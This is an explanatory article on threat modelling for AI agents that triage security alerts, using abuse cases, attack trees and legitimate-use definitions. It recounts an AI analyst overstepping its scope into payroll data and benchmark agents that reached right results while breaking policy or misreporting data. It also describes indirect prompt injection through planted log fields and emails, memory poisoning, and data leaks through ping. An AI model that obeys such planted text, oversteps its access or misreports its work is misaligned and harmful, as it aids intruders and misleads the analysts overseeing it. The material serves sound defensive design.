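# Abuse cases and attack trees for AI agents that run security operations

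## What are abuse cases, attack trees and AI-run security operations?

Abuse cases and attack trees are two methods for working out how a system could cause harm. An abuse case describes a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that results in harm. An attack tree is a diagram with a harmful outcome at the root and the steps that would lead to it below. Security engineers began using both for ordinary software around 2000. They can also apply them to a security agent, which is a language model that uses tools to do security work such as judging alerts or containing an intrusion. Such an agent reads text that attackers wrote and has powers they would like to use.

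### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for intruders. Most of its work starts from logs, the records that machines and programs keep of what happens on them, such as who signed in, which program started and which outside address it contacted. Even a modest company produces more log entries than people could read, so a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs in one place, compares entries from different machines as they arrive, and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes the SIEM as the analytical backbone of several SOCs. Further alerts come from monitoring software on individual computers.

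An alert flags activity that may be an attack. Forty failed sign-ins within an hour could be a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords against many accounts, or an office printer still using an old password. Triage is the work of deciding whether the alert is a real attack, a false alarm or unclear, and who should handle it. The analyst looks up the address behind the sign-ins, checks whether any attempt succeeded, reads related alerts, and then closes the case or passes it on. If the attack is real, the next step is containment, such as disabling the account or isolating a computer from the network.

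Mistakes in this work vary widely in how much harm they do. An analyst who chases a false alarm loses an hour. One who closes a real alert gives the intruder days to keep working, and one who contains a false alarm may lock colleagues out or stop a server that customers depend on. Vinay attributes the interest in AI to analysts' workload, chronic understaffing and increasingly complex threats.

### Scripts and agents

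SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models arrived. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has automation rules that assign incidents to staff, close known false positives, change an incident's severity or start a playbook, which is a set of response procedures. This kind of software is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. People write every condition and step in advance, so even a bad script takes the same path for the same input, and a reviewer can read that path before it runs.

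Automation without language models can already respond to attacks without asking a person first. In 2023 Microsoft introduced a feature that isolates computers, disables compromised accounts and blocks hostile addresses during an attack, within policies set beforehand. A language-model agent differs in how it chooses an action.

A language model by itself can summarise an alert or explain a suspicious email, but it cannot run a query or fetch a log, and it carries nothing over from one question to the next, as Vinay notes of early text-only systems. An agent puts the model in a loop with tools. The model reasons about the case, picks a tool, calls it, reads the result and revises its plan.

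Elastic, which sells a SIEM, built a test that shows how much depends on the model in that loop. The company planted a synthetic intrusion in a live system and gave every model the same agent, the same tools and the same 21 requests. Written instructions told the model to confirm the threat before responding, but the model chose which tools to call, in what order and with what parameters. A full response meant checking a file's fingerprint against VirusTotal (a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus engines), searching the logs for supporting evidence, finding the colleague on call, opening a case and setting up a chat channel. Some models gave a verdict on the file without ever calling VirusTotal. Elastic considers a confident answer given without checking to be the most dangerous failure of such an agent, because a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell it from a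 sound one.

Errors also build on each other. Vinay describes how a wrong first hypothesis leads an agent to a poor query, whose results mislead it further. A reviewer cannot find this fault by reading the code, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote.

### What agents may do without a person

The agents on sale in 2026 investigate and reach verdicts unprompted, and some also close alerts. They generally need a person's approval before containing a threat, unless the customer has decided otherwise.

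The Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft Defender already closes alerts routinely. It starts automatically when a relevant alert appears, resolves the alert as a false positive if it judges it false, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges it real. Microsoft offers this as a finished feature for emails that staff report as phishing, and as a preview for certain cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert, including password sprays. The agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, and for phishing it also needs permission to read the content of emails. None of these permissions lets it disable an account. An analyst picks up the cases that the agent thinks are real, but a real attack that it has resolved as false drops out of the open work. The agent's written explanation then helps only if someone goes back to read it.

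*Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, reports that the phishing version identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. This vendor figure covers attacks found, not how often the agent closes alerts about real attacks, which is the rate an attacker would care about.

Google's equivalent does more of the investigating. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, automatic investigation is on by default once a customer has opted in, and it begins five minutes after an alert so that late log entries can arrive. The agent first looks for signs that the alert is harmless, and ends the investigation if it rates the risk as low. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and chooses further searches based on what it finds.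 An investigation takes 60 seconds on average. The agent then gives an analyst a verdict, a confidence level and suggested next steps. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* leaves the final decision with a human, although the agent in effect makes a decision when it ends a case early.

The same company is moving towards agents that act on threats. In June, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) reported in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent had investigated over 5 million alerts, and said it can help automate alert closure and remediation. A preview feature combines agents with fixed playbooks to contain attacks, while analysts keep control of high-impact actions. The 5 million figure measures how much the agent has been used, not how many of its verdicts were right.

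CrowdStrike lets its customers decide how much its agents may do on their own. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* explains that, by default, the company's ready-made agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations, and any action that affects the customer's systems needs explicit configuration. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* offers a level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution, so two companies can buy the same product and end up with agents that are dangerous in quite different ways. CrowdStrike also advertises over 98% accuracy in triage, measured as agreement with the decisions of its own expert team. That could still mean nearly 20 disagreements in every 1,000 detections, and the percentage does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

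Microsoft went further on 17 November 2026 with Perception, a platform of cooperating agents. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists agents for alert triage and attack investigation among those generally available. Playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets the customer's conditions, but security teams must approve high-impact actions. Microsoft says its agents can contain threats, but is less clear about whether they can make repairs. In the product description, "green" agents remediate and harden systems, while in the FAQ they recommend actions. A buyer would have to check the settings to know which is correct.

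How customers use this freedom is harder to establish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, all at organisations with 200 or more employees. Of these, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Some 47% have people execute actions or approve them first, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the pollster, Strike48, is a security startup and "high autonomy" could mean closing spam reports at one company and disabling accounts at another. They do suggest that full human control is no longer universal.

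### Indirect prompt injection

A language model used in security operations receives the operator's instructions, the alert, the log lines and the body of a suspicious email as one run of text. No known technique makes a model distinguish instructions from data every time. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions or misleading text in data that the model will later read as part of its task. The method is indirect because the attacker never needs to converse with the model.

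A security agent has to read text from strangers, because that text is the evidence it examines. Most other AI systems could read less of it. A calendar assistant, for example, might lose little by ignoring mail from unknown senders. Intruders write some of the evidence themselves, including the names of malware files and the commands those files run. A web server commonly records the address a visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser reported, and many systems log the user name from a failed sign-in. So a person with no account, who has broken into nothing, can often get a few words into a company's logs just by visiting its website. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) lists log entries, email bodies and ticket notes as places where attackers can plant text for an agent to summarise.

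The planted text can give the agent an order or a false explanation, such as one that makes an attack look like scheduled maintenance. Human analysts fall for false explanations too, but wording that fools an agent once may work again on every alert of the same kind, and at every organisation that runs the same model.

What an attacker can achieve depends on what the agent can do. In suppression, the agent judges a real attack harmless, leaves it out of a summary or closes the alert. In induced action, the attacker leads the agent to take a harmful action that its permissions allow, such as isolating a healthy server. The power to close alerts is enough for suppression, but induced action requires a power such as isolating servers.

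Pedro Soares, national security officer at Microsoft Portugal, says in Dinheiro Vivo's *Agentes a vigiar agentes* that no technology today guarantees that a model will never follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document, web page or tool. Microsoft therefore relies on limits outside the model. For example, if a malicious document tells the agent to send data to an unauthorised server, the operating system blocks the connection.

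Harm can also occur without an attacker. Patel describes an AI analyst at a large financial firm that queried personnel and payroll data during a phishing investigation, trying to gather full context on an employee. Nobody had approved that scope, but the software enforced no rule against it. Patel does not name the firm, so the story is more illustration than evidence, but vague requests and broad access are common.

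### The two methods

Software designers commonly describe a planned system through use cases, which are step-by-step accounts of how a user gets something useful out of it. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, Fox and McDermott (1999) adapted this form to describe harm. They did so because security specialists relied on mathematical models that few other people could follow, while the market was pushing programmers without that training to build software with security features. Their descriptions were considerably easier to understand than a mathematical model and used a notation that designers already knew, though they did not claim to have solved the shortage of expertise.

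A year later Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed a closely related idea, misuse cases, which show unwanted behaviour in the same diagram as wanted behaviour so that a designer can see which function each threat endangers.

Attack trees became widely known through an article that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in December 1999. Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories had earlier described very similar "threat trees". Both resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use to trace how a machine could fail. Unlike a mechanical fault, though, an attack is planned by someone looking for the easiest way in.

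Suppose a company runs an agent that triages its security alerts and can isolate an office computer. In one abuse case, an outsider with a stolen password plants misleading text in the records of their own activity. The agent closes the resulting alert as a false alarm, no analyst looks at it, and the outsider steals customer data. The abuse case is an account of who does what and who is harmed, so a manager who has never opened a log file can follow it and object to it.

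However, it covers only one route. An attack tree would put the harm at the root ("analysts never act on a real intrusion alert") and lay out below it the ways to get there, showing where one step is enough and where several must be combined. Planted text is one way. An intruder might also take over an analyst's account and close the alert by hand, or change the SIEM's rules so that it raises no alert. If the agent learns from feedback, a false lesson could have the same effect. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, lets authorised staff save lessons about email alerts, which it then applies to similar ones. Taking over the account and changing the rules don't involve deceiving a language model, so a team that thought only about prompt injection would have left both routes open. An attack tree is also limited, because it contains only the routes its makers thought of.

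## How is the agent's legitimate use defined?

Before writing an abuse case or drawing an attack tree for an agent, someone has to decide what the agent is for. That decision goes into a legitimate-use definition, a written statement of what the agent may do, on whose authority, on what evidence and within what limits. Dashti and Radomirović (2018) explain in *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* that security objectives determine what counts as a misuse, so a search for misuses cannot produce those objectives. One of their examples is a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. The error message helps a forgetful member, but it also lets a stranger find out whether a public figure has an account by entering that person's address. This is a misuse only if membership should stay private, which someone must decide before looking for misuses.

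A list of permissions is not enough to define legitimate use. In another of their examples, reporters on a news site moderate readers' comments, and a dishonest reporter uses that power to silence critics without ever exceeding it. An agent's power to close alerts can be misused in the same way. The agent could close an alert about a scan of the company's web server because the scanning address belongs to a testing firm that the company hired, or because an intruder wrote a false explanation into the browser name. The system records the same action either way. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, calls this kind of misuse abuse of legitimate functionality. Nobody fakes an identity or breaks a login, and a review that checks one component at a time finds nothing wrong.

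### Why programs are easier to define

Permissions work better for ordinary software than for agents because ordinary software has fixed tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows what the app does, picks permissions from a set list and asks the user to accept them. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the work goes on. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, gives the example of a tool that sends money. Using the tool is right if the user asked the agent to refund someone and wrong during most other tasks, but a fixed list of allowed tools would either permit it in both cases or block it in both.

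One way to define legitimate use is to write a new policy for each task. In *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a language model generates the policy from trusted context only, and ordinary software enforces it. This suits an assistant that starts from its user's request better than a triage agent that starts from an alert, because much of what distinguishes one alert from another is text that outsiders may have written. But a triage agent has a much narrower range of tasks than a general assistant, so people can write most of its definition of legitimate use once, by hand.

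A company cannot write a rule that recognises whether the agent had a good reason to act. Software can check whether an alert is low severity or a device is a laptop, but not whether the agent understood the logs. A second language model could judge the reasoning, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a check correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. It therefore helps to separate the limits that ordinary software can enforce from the standards of evidence that people have to review. Even perfect enforcement would not show that the rules capture what the company wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem.

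### Purpose and authority

In an invented example, a mid-sized company's security team runs an agent that handles alerts. The agent can query logs, write case notes, close low-severity alerts, isolate laptops and disable ordinary accounts. It needs an analyst's approval to isolate a server or disable an administrator account. It reads web logs, emails that staff report as suspicious, and its own notes on past cases.

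The definition starts with the agent's purpose, which can cause harm if it is carelessly worded. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries warn that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to keep the alert queue short could do so by closing every alert. The company instead asks its agent to find out whether each alert describes a real attack, limit the damage if it does, and escalate anything it cannot settle. The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. For this agent, those include never deleting logs and never changing its own permissions.

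The next step is to list who may instruct the agent. The head of the security team writes the agent's standing instructions, and analysts on shift can make requests about particular cases. The SIEM can start the agent by raising an alert but has no authority over the verdict. An employee who reports an email can ask for a verdict but cannot choose it.

In the agencies' example of what can happen without such a list, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. To prevent this, the definition should limit each request to what the person making it could have done directly.

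Feedback that an agent remembers also counts as instruction. Microsoft lets anyone with at least the triage agent's permissions teach it lessons about email alerts, but only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson afterwards, so an analyst who saves a bad one by mistake might need an administrator to remove it.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. It marks the outside people and systems involved, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the paths between them. Analysts then draw trust boundaries wherever a path connects parts that deserve different levels of trust. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a risk-assessment method that begins with a similar analysis, uses the diagram to list what needs protecting and to find the routes by which an attack could arrive.

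In the example, a visitor's request crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the web server. The server writes part of the request into a log, the SIEM collects the log, and the agent queries it. A suspicious email crosses a trust boundary at the mail server and reaches the agent when an employee reports it. The company controls every system that stores the visitor's and sender's words, but this doesn't make the words more reliable.

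Another boundary lies between the agent's model and its tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking every request it makes before carrying it out. If the model requests that a server be isolated, the software blocks the request until an analyst approves it, whatever the reason for the request.

The diagram also contains a loop, because the agent writes case notes and later reads them. An outsider's text that gets into the notes could later look like the agent's own finding. The same paper describes a similar vulnerability in ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's Memories feature, where users would expect only their own preferences, and the app would then send their later conversations to an attacker's server.

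### Who can write each field

A single log entry contains both the company's text and the visitor's, so a line on a diagram is too coarse to separate them. The company therefore records who can write each field in the log.

| Source | Field | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web log | Time and response code | The web server |
| Web log | Visitor's network address | The web server, from the connection; a visitor can change it by connecting through another machine |
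| Web log | Requested page and browser name | The visitor, almost freely |
| Reported email | Display name, subject, body and attachments | The sender, almost freely |
| Reported email | Result of checks on the sender's domain | The company's mail server |
| Reported email | Comment on the report | The employee |
| Past case notes | Summary and verdict | The agent, possibly repeating text from any field above |

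The company can't just remove the fields that outsiders write, because those fields hold much of the evidence. Van hamme and colleagues face the same problem with customer emails, which their example agent has to process as part of its job.

Instead, the company adopts an evidence rule. The agent may treat any text as a lead, but before closing an alert or containing a threat, it needs at least one supporting fact that an outsider could not simply have written. The server's response code could qualify, but the browser name could not. A case note qualifies only if the fact behind it does. The rule is not foolproof, because a fact can be authentic without showing that an action is safe. For example, a passed check on the sender's domain shows where an email came from, but not whether the sender is honest.

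Checking the rule requires knowing what the agent relied on. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal function that traces every input to its sources and another that identifies which inputs acted as instructions behind an action. It doesn't claim that either can be built perfectly. Labelling log fields helps a company trace sources, but only partly. Finding out which words led a language model to its verdict is much harder, and the agent's written explanation may not reveal them.

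### The authority table

For each tool, the definition sets out the scope, the conditions, who decides and whether anyone can undo the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

| Action | Scope and conditions | Who decides | Can someone undo it? |
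|---|---|---|---|
| Query logs | Security logs, read only | Agent | Nothing changes, but the agent may see private data |
| Write case notes | Its own cases | Agent | An analyst can correct a note, but the agent may already have relied on it |
| Close an alert | Low severity in the SIEM's rating | Agent | An analyst can reopen it if someone notices |
| Close a more serious alert | Any higher severity | Analyst | As above, with more at stake during the delay |
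| Isolate a laptop | Staff laptops in the device inventory | Agent | Yes, but the user loses working time |
| Disable an ordinary account | Individual staff accounts without administrator rights | Agent | Yes, but the user loses working time |
| Isolate a server | Any server | Analyst approves | Yes, but customers may lose a service meanwhile |
| Disable an administrator account | Any administrator account | Analyst approves | Yes, but the team may lose access it needs during an attack |
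| Delete logs, change alert rules or change its own permissions | Never | Not available to the agent | Deleted logs may be gone for good |

The agent must not be able to change an alert's severity, or it could downgrade a serious alert and then close it. Whether a device counts as a laptop must depend on the inventory, not on the device's name. "Ordinary account" in the table must exclude accounts that belong to programs rather than people. Disabling the account that runs a database could stop a server just as isolating the server would, so the company treats such accounts like servers and requires approval.

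The scope also has to cover how the agent uses a tool. Claude Code, a programming agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its makers mistakenly let it run ping, a simple connection test, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through ping's address lookup.

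The table sets conditions for isolating a laptop but doesn't limit how many can be isolated, so the agent could isolate every laptop in the company without breaking a rule. Some people would say the table already allows too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and disabling an account is not always low-risk. For example, disabling the payroll manager's account on payday could cause serious problems.

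The agent's login must match the table. Microsoft recommends giving its triage agent a separate identity with only the permissions it needs. A customer can connect an existing user account instead, but the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions, including ones nobody meant to give it.

Finally, the definition states what counts as failure. The agent fails if it misses a real attack or takes a harmful action. It also fails if it acts without a required approval or reaches a verdict without the evidence the rule requires, even if the result is good.

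### Two borderline cases

Suppose an alert shows that one outside address asked the web server for hundreds of pages that do not exist. The agent checks the response codes, finds that every request failed, and closes the alert. But an intruder had already broken in from a different address, which was not in the alert and which the agent had no particular reason to suspect. The agent missed a real attack, but it stayed within its authority and relied on response codes, which the intruder could not write.

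The company should count this as a failure but not as abuse. It belongs in the agent's error rate, and the definition should state what rate the company will accept. Van hamme and colleagues argue that accidents still need the same rigour as attacks. In their example, a developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the word "unpaid" when it writes the database command and cancels paid bookings too.

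Small changes to the story would change the judgement. The agent would have broken the evidence rule if it had closed the alert without checking the response codes, much as some models in Elastic's test gave verdicts on a file without looking it up. If the intruder had sent the noisy requests on purpose, knowing that the agent would close the alert and treat related activity as harmless, the same error would be part of an abuse case.

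The other case is a correct action taken for a bad reason. An outsider posing as a security company sends an email saying that one of the organization's laptops is infected. An employee reports the email, and the agent isolates the laptop without checking anything else. The laptop does carry malware, but the outsider put it there to see whether the agent would obey, and the next email could name a healthy laptop.

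The framework by Siu and colleagues is inconsistent about whether the source of an instruction matters. In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website instructs it to use a particular payment method. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formal definition gives the opposite result. Let A mean "the action serves the task" and S mean "every instruction behind it came from an authenticated source". Leaving aside their other conditions, the definition requires A and (S or A), which is equivalent to A alone, so the source of the instruction makes no difference.

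They were right to include the "or A", because someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey a stranger's instructions, and security teams also act on tips from outsiders. The evidence rule handles this better. Under that rule, the email may prompt an investigation, but the agent may isolate the laptop only if the company's own logs support doing so. The agent's action was therefore not legitimate, although the laptop did need isolating. If the agent had first found the malware's traffic in the logs, the action would have been legitimate regardless of who sent the email.

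Tests that score only the outcome miss this kind of breach. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined tasks that three models had completed in a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. It classed between 27% and 78% of the reported successes as "corrupt successes", in which the agent reached the right result but broke a policy, misreported data or committed some other violation on the way. The range is rough, because GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, and a manual check of 131 cases also found flaws in the benchmark. Customer service also differs from security work, but a test of the alert-handling agent that checked only whether isolated laptops carried malware would count the outsider's rehearsal as a success.

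## How is an abuse case for a security agent written?

Once the company has defined legitimate use, it can describe how its alert-handling agent might cause harm. In Fox and McDermott's abuse cases, the harm may be to the system, a stakeholder or an actor, meaning a person or outside system that interacts with the system.

They count an interaction as complete only when it has caused actual harm. In their example, someone learns a session key, the secret that protects an encrypted conversation. This isn't yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read or change anything. It becomes one if the person posts the key on a public website. Similarly, an abuse case for the agent has to continue past "planted text changed the verdict" to the point where someone loses something, such as customer records or a day's work, and it should describe that loss in the users' own terms.

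### Actors and their access

Someone who controls a whole machine can do almost any harm, so a designer learns very little from a case that assumes total control. Fox and McDermott look for the least privilege the abuse requires, then describe the range from there up to the most that the designers intend to deal with. In their example, an outsider browses exercises containing attack tools in an internet-based teaching lab for students. The range starts at one-time control of a single student's session and ends with installing modified system programs as an administrator. For the alert-handling agent, the range often starts lower, because a visitor without an account can write into the web log.

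An abuse case should describe each actor's skills, objectives and resources, including helpers, tools and time. One of the lab's actors, the "Script Kiddie", works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target. Another, the "Nazgul", works for an organisation with a budget, may practise on a copy of the system, and spends up to 90 days. These numbers are assumptions, but designers can use them to argue that a defence is good enough against a particular actor. For example, short encryption keys might stop the Script Kiddie but not the Nazgul. Practice also matters for security agents, because an attacker who can buy the same product can test different texts on it in private.

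If an ordinary user might turn malicious, the malicious version of that role is a separate actor, so the lab has both a "Student" and a "Malicious Student". The company would also add a "Malicious Analyst".

Fox and McDermott write abuse cases one step behind the use cases. They list the malicious actors, name the abuse cases for each, and add details as the design becomes clearer. They then check that the cases are about equally detailed and that there aren't too many. For example, two password thefts that differ only in the command shell should usually be one case. Finally, they check that every case ends in harm and ask users and customers whether a critical one is missing. The abuse cases are deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, and Fox and McDermott consider them unsuitable as high-assurance tools.

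### Threats beside normal uses

Fox and McDermott keep abuse cases in separate diagrams. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl draw misuse cases in inverted colours beside the normal uses and connect the two with arrows. In their online shop example, a crook can flood the system largely through its normal functions. The diagram also shows countermeasures, such as blocking repeated registrations, with arrows to the misuses they prevent or detect.

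Drawing the agent's functions and their possible misuses together helps a designer judge whether each function is worth including. If a convenient function makes a dangerous misuse possible, it also needs a defence against that misuse, and the designer may drop the function instead. For example, letting the agent disable accounts without approval saves time during an attack, but the company then needs protection against false lockouts.

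Sometimes a function that can be abused has to stay. Røstad, in *An extended misuse case notation*, gives the example of hospital record systems that let staff override access controls in an emergency. The override must always be available, so an insider can also use it to snoop. Røstad adds symbols for insiders and for built-in weaknesses like this one, and suggests auditing and staff training as countermeasures.

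### Deriving an attacker's goals

These methods still depend on someone thinking of the misuse. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, starts from what the system should achieve and negates it. The result is an anti-goal, something an attacker might want. The method has six steps:

1. Negate each security goal.
2. Ask who would benefit.
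3. Ask why they would want it, which may reveal larger aims and other threats.
4. Ask how they could achieve it, until every part is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the system.
5. Work out what the attacker can observe and control.
6. List the capabilities that the attacker would need.

One goal for an online bank is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. The anti-goal is that a thief knows both, and the thief's larger aim is to steal money. The thief could start with an account number and try different PINs, which banks commonly prevent by limiting the number of attempts. But the thief could also try one PIN on many account numbers, so no account receives many attempts. Other researchers had already reported the second attack against a real bank.

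Suppose the company's goal for its agent is that every real intrusion that raises an alert either reaches an analyst or ends before it does damage. The anti-goal is an intrusion that raises an alert, reaches no analyst and continues. An outside thief or an employee stealing data would benefit, because both need time to copy records. The agent is allowed to close only low-severity alerts, so the attacker needs both the SIEM to rate the alert as low and the agent to judge it harmless. An attacker might meet the first condition by working slowly, so the company also has to protect the way it rates alerts.

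Van Lamsweerde had tried the method in only four case studies when he published it, although the goal-based method it builds on had been used in more than 25 industrial projects.

### A template

Sindre and Opdahl's template for misuse cases has many fields, and they don't expect anyone to fill them all in at the start. The shorter template below combines some of those fields with Fox and McDermott's descriptions of actors and privilege.

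| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Actor | Who is involved, with their resources, skills and objectives |
| Access | The least access that is enough, and the most that the company will consider |
| Prerequisites | What must already hold before the steps can work |
| Trigger | The event that starts the agent |
| Steps | What everyone does, in order, until the harm occurs |
| Harmful result | Who loses what, in words a manager would use |
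| Rule broken | The part of the legitimate-use definition that the agent broke, if any |
| Signs | Records or events that could reveal the problem |
| Requirement | What the company will now insist on |

An analyst can also use the prerequisites to identify defences, since removing one stops that version of the attack. Sindre and Opdahl point out that the "rule broken" field can show that a rule is too weak. An analyst can fill in this field using the four properties in the framework by Siu and colleagues: the agent pursues an authorised task, each action serves that task, commands come from authenticated sources, and information stays within its privilege boundaries.

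The last field should state the condition that must hold and leave the choice of mechanism for later. The 2026 survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes how developers choose the losses they want to prevent, derive safety requirements from them, and turn these into limits on where information may flow and the order in which the agent may use its tools. It also mentions a project that included security concerns in its requirements but left organisation-specific safeguards out of the prototype, so completing the template does not guarantee that the safeguards will be built.

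### Finding cases

Fernandez, VanHilst and colleagues (2006), in *Defining Security Requirements Through Misuse Actions*, look for threats systematically by going through every action in every use case and asking how an insider or outsider could subvert it. For opening an account at an investment company, they list eight threats, including a customer who is an impostor and a manager who creates an extra account with the customer's details. Checking every action doesn't guarantee a complete list, but it gives them some confidence that they have considered the important attacks. A follow-up, *Eliciting Security Requirements Through Misuse Activities* (2008), also considers the type of misuse, such as a breach of confidentiality.

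*Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases* (Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack, 2004) borrows a technique from chemical engineering in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "other than", "early" and "late" to each part of a plant. The guide words prompt the team to consider less obvious failures, such as a valve that opens halfway or too slowly, as well as the obvious one of a valve that fails to open. The paper applies these words to the actors, connections and steps of a use case.

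For a security agent, the company can ask five questions about each permitted use. The table gives sample answers for three uses.

| Question | Judge an alert | Contain a threat | Write a case note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone suppress it? | A false explanation leads the agent to close a real alert | The agent mistakes an infected laptop for a server and waits for approval | The note leaves out a second infected laptop |
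| Could someone misdirect it? | The agent investigates the wrong address | The agent disables an innocent employee's account | The note blames the wrong person |
| Could it disclose something? | The agent looks up private data that it doesn't need | An intruder whose stolen account stops working learns that the company has noticed | The agent copies a password from a log into a note |
| Could someone exhaust it? | Thousands of trivial alerts delay an important one | The agent isolates so many laptops that staff can't work | Long notes hide the important line |
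| Could it corrupt later sessions? | The agent learns to treat an attacker's address as harmless | After many false lockouts, analysts restore accounts without checking | The agent later reads planted text as its own finding |

Srivatanakul and colleagues warn that guide words produce a lot of repetition, and that an apparent repeat may be a slightly different threat. The same will be true of these questions, so someone has to compare the answers before merging them.

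The questions also help the company avoid what Dashti and Radomirović call orphan misuse cases, which ignore the uses of the system being studied. A case called "prompt injection", with "filter the input" as its remedy, would be an orphan because it would fit any agent that reads outside text and doesn't identify which of the agent's powers the attacker wants to exploit.

### Case one: an outsider has a real intrusion closed

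| Field | Case |
|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider with moderate skill and several weeks to spare, who wants customer records to sell |
| Access | At least a visitor's access to the website; at most one stolen staff password |
| Prerequisites | The website has a flaw that exposes customer records; the SIEM rates the resulting alert as low severity; the agent reads the browser name |
| Trigger | The SIEM raises an alert about unusual requests |
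| Steps | The outsider requests records slowly and writes a false explanation into the browser name, presenting the requests as an authorised security test. The agent accepts it and closes the alert. No analyst reopens it, and the outsider keeps copying records for a week. |
| Harmful result | A criminal has thousands of customers' personal details |
| Rule broken | The evidence rule, because the agent relied only on text that a visitor wrote |
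| Signs | The case note cites nothing but the browser name; the web server sent unusually large amounts of data; the security team had no test planned |
| Requirement | The agent may close an alert as a test only if the security team's own list shows that test, at that time and from that address |

The agent makes its mistake when it closes the alert, but the case continues until the outsider has the records. Without that last step, a manager couldn't tell what harm a week's delay might cause. The outsider gives the agent a false explanation rather than a command, so checking that commands come from authenticated sources wouldn't necessarily stop this attack.

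Someone can find the first sign only if the agent records what it relied on. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), another survey, recommends that agents keep an evidence ledger and distinguish observed facts from hypotheses and generated text. If the agent had filled it in accurately, a ledger could have shown an analyst that nothing in the company's own records supported the verdict.

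Fox and McDermott treat an abuse case as a family of related interactions, so the company can add variants to the same case. In one variant, the agent writes in its notes that the outsider's address belongs to a testing firm, then uses the note to close the next alert.

### Case two: an outsider has an innocent employee's account disabled

| Field | Case |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster with little technical skill, who has sent the company a false invoice and wants the clerk who would question it out of the way |
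| Access | At least the public sign-in page and the clerk's user name; at most a colleague's mailbox |
| Prerequisites | The fraudster can guess the user name from the clerk's email address; the agent accepts failed sign-ins as evidence that someone has taken over an account |
| Trigger | An employee reports a suspicious email |
| Steps | The fraudster tries hundreds of wrong passwords on the clerk's account, then emails another employee to warn that the account has been hijacked. The employee reports the email. The agent finds the failed sign-ins in the company's log and disables the account. A colleague who doesn't know the supplier pays the invoice. |
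| Harmful result | The clerk loses an afternoon's work and the company loses the money |
| Rule broken | None as written |
| Signs | Every attempt to sign in failed; the attempts began shortly before the email arrived; the clerk calls the help desk |
| Requirement | The agent may disable an account only if there is evidence that someone else got in, such as a successful sign-in from an unfamiliar device |

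The evidence rule doesn't prevent this attack, because the company's own server wrote the record of the failed sign-ins. The record is accurate, but the fraudster caused the events it describes. The company therefore needs to consider which events an outsider could easily cause, as well as who can write each field.

Dashti and Radomirović describe a similar problem in a building that unlocks all its doors during a fire. An arsonist who wants to reach a safe can start a real fire, and the safety system will unlock the doors. The system works as its designers intended, and they can't remove this function without endangering the people inside.

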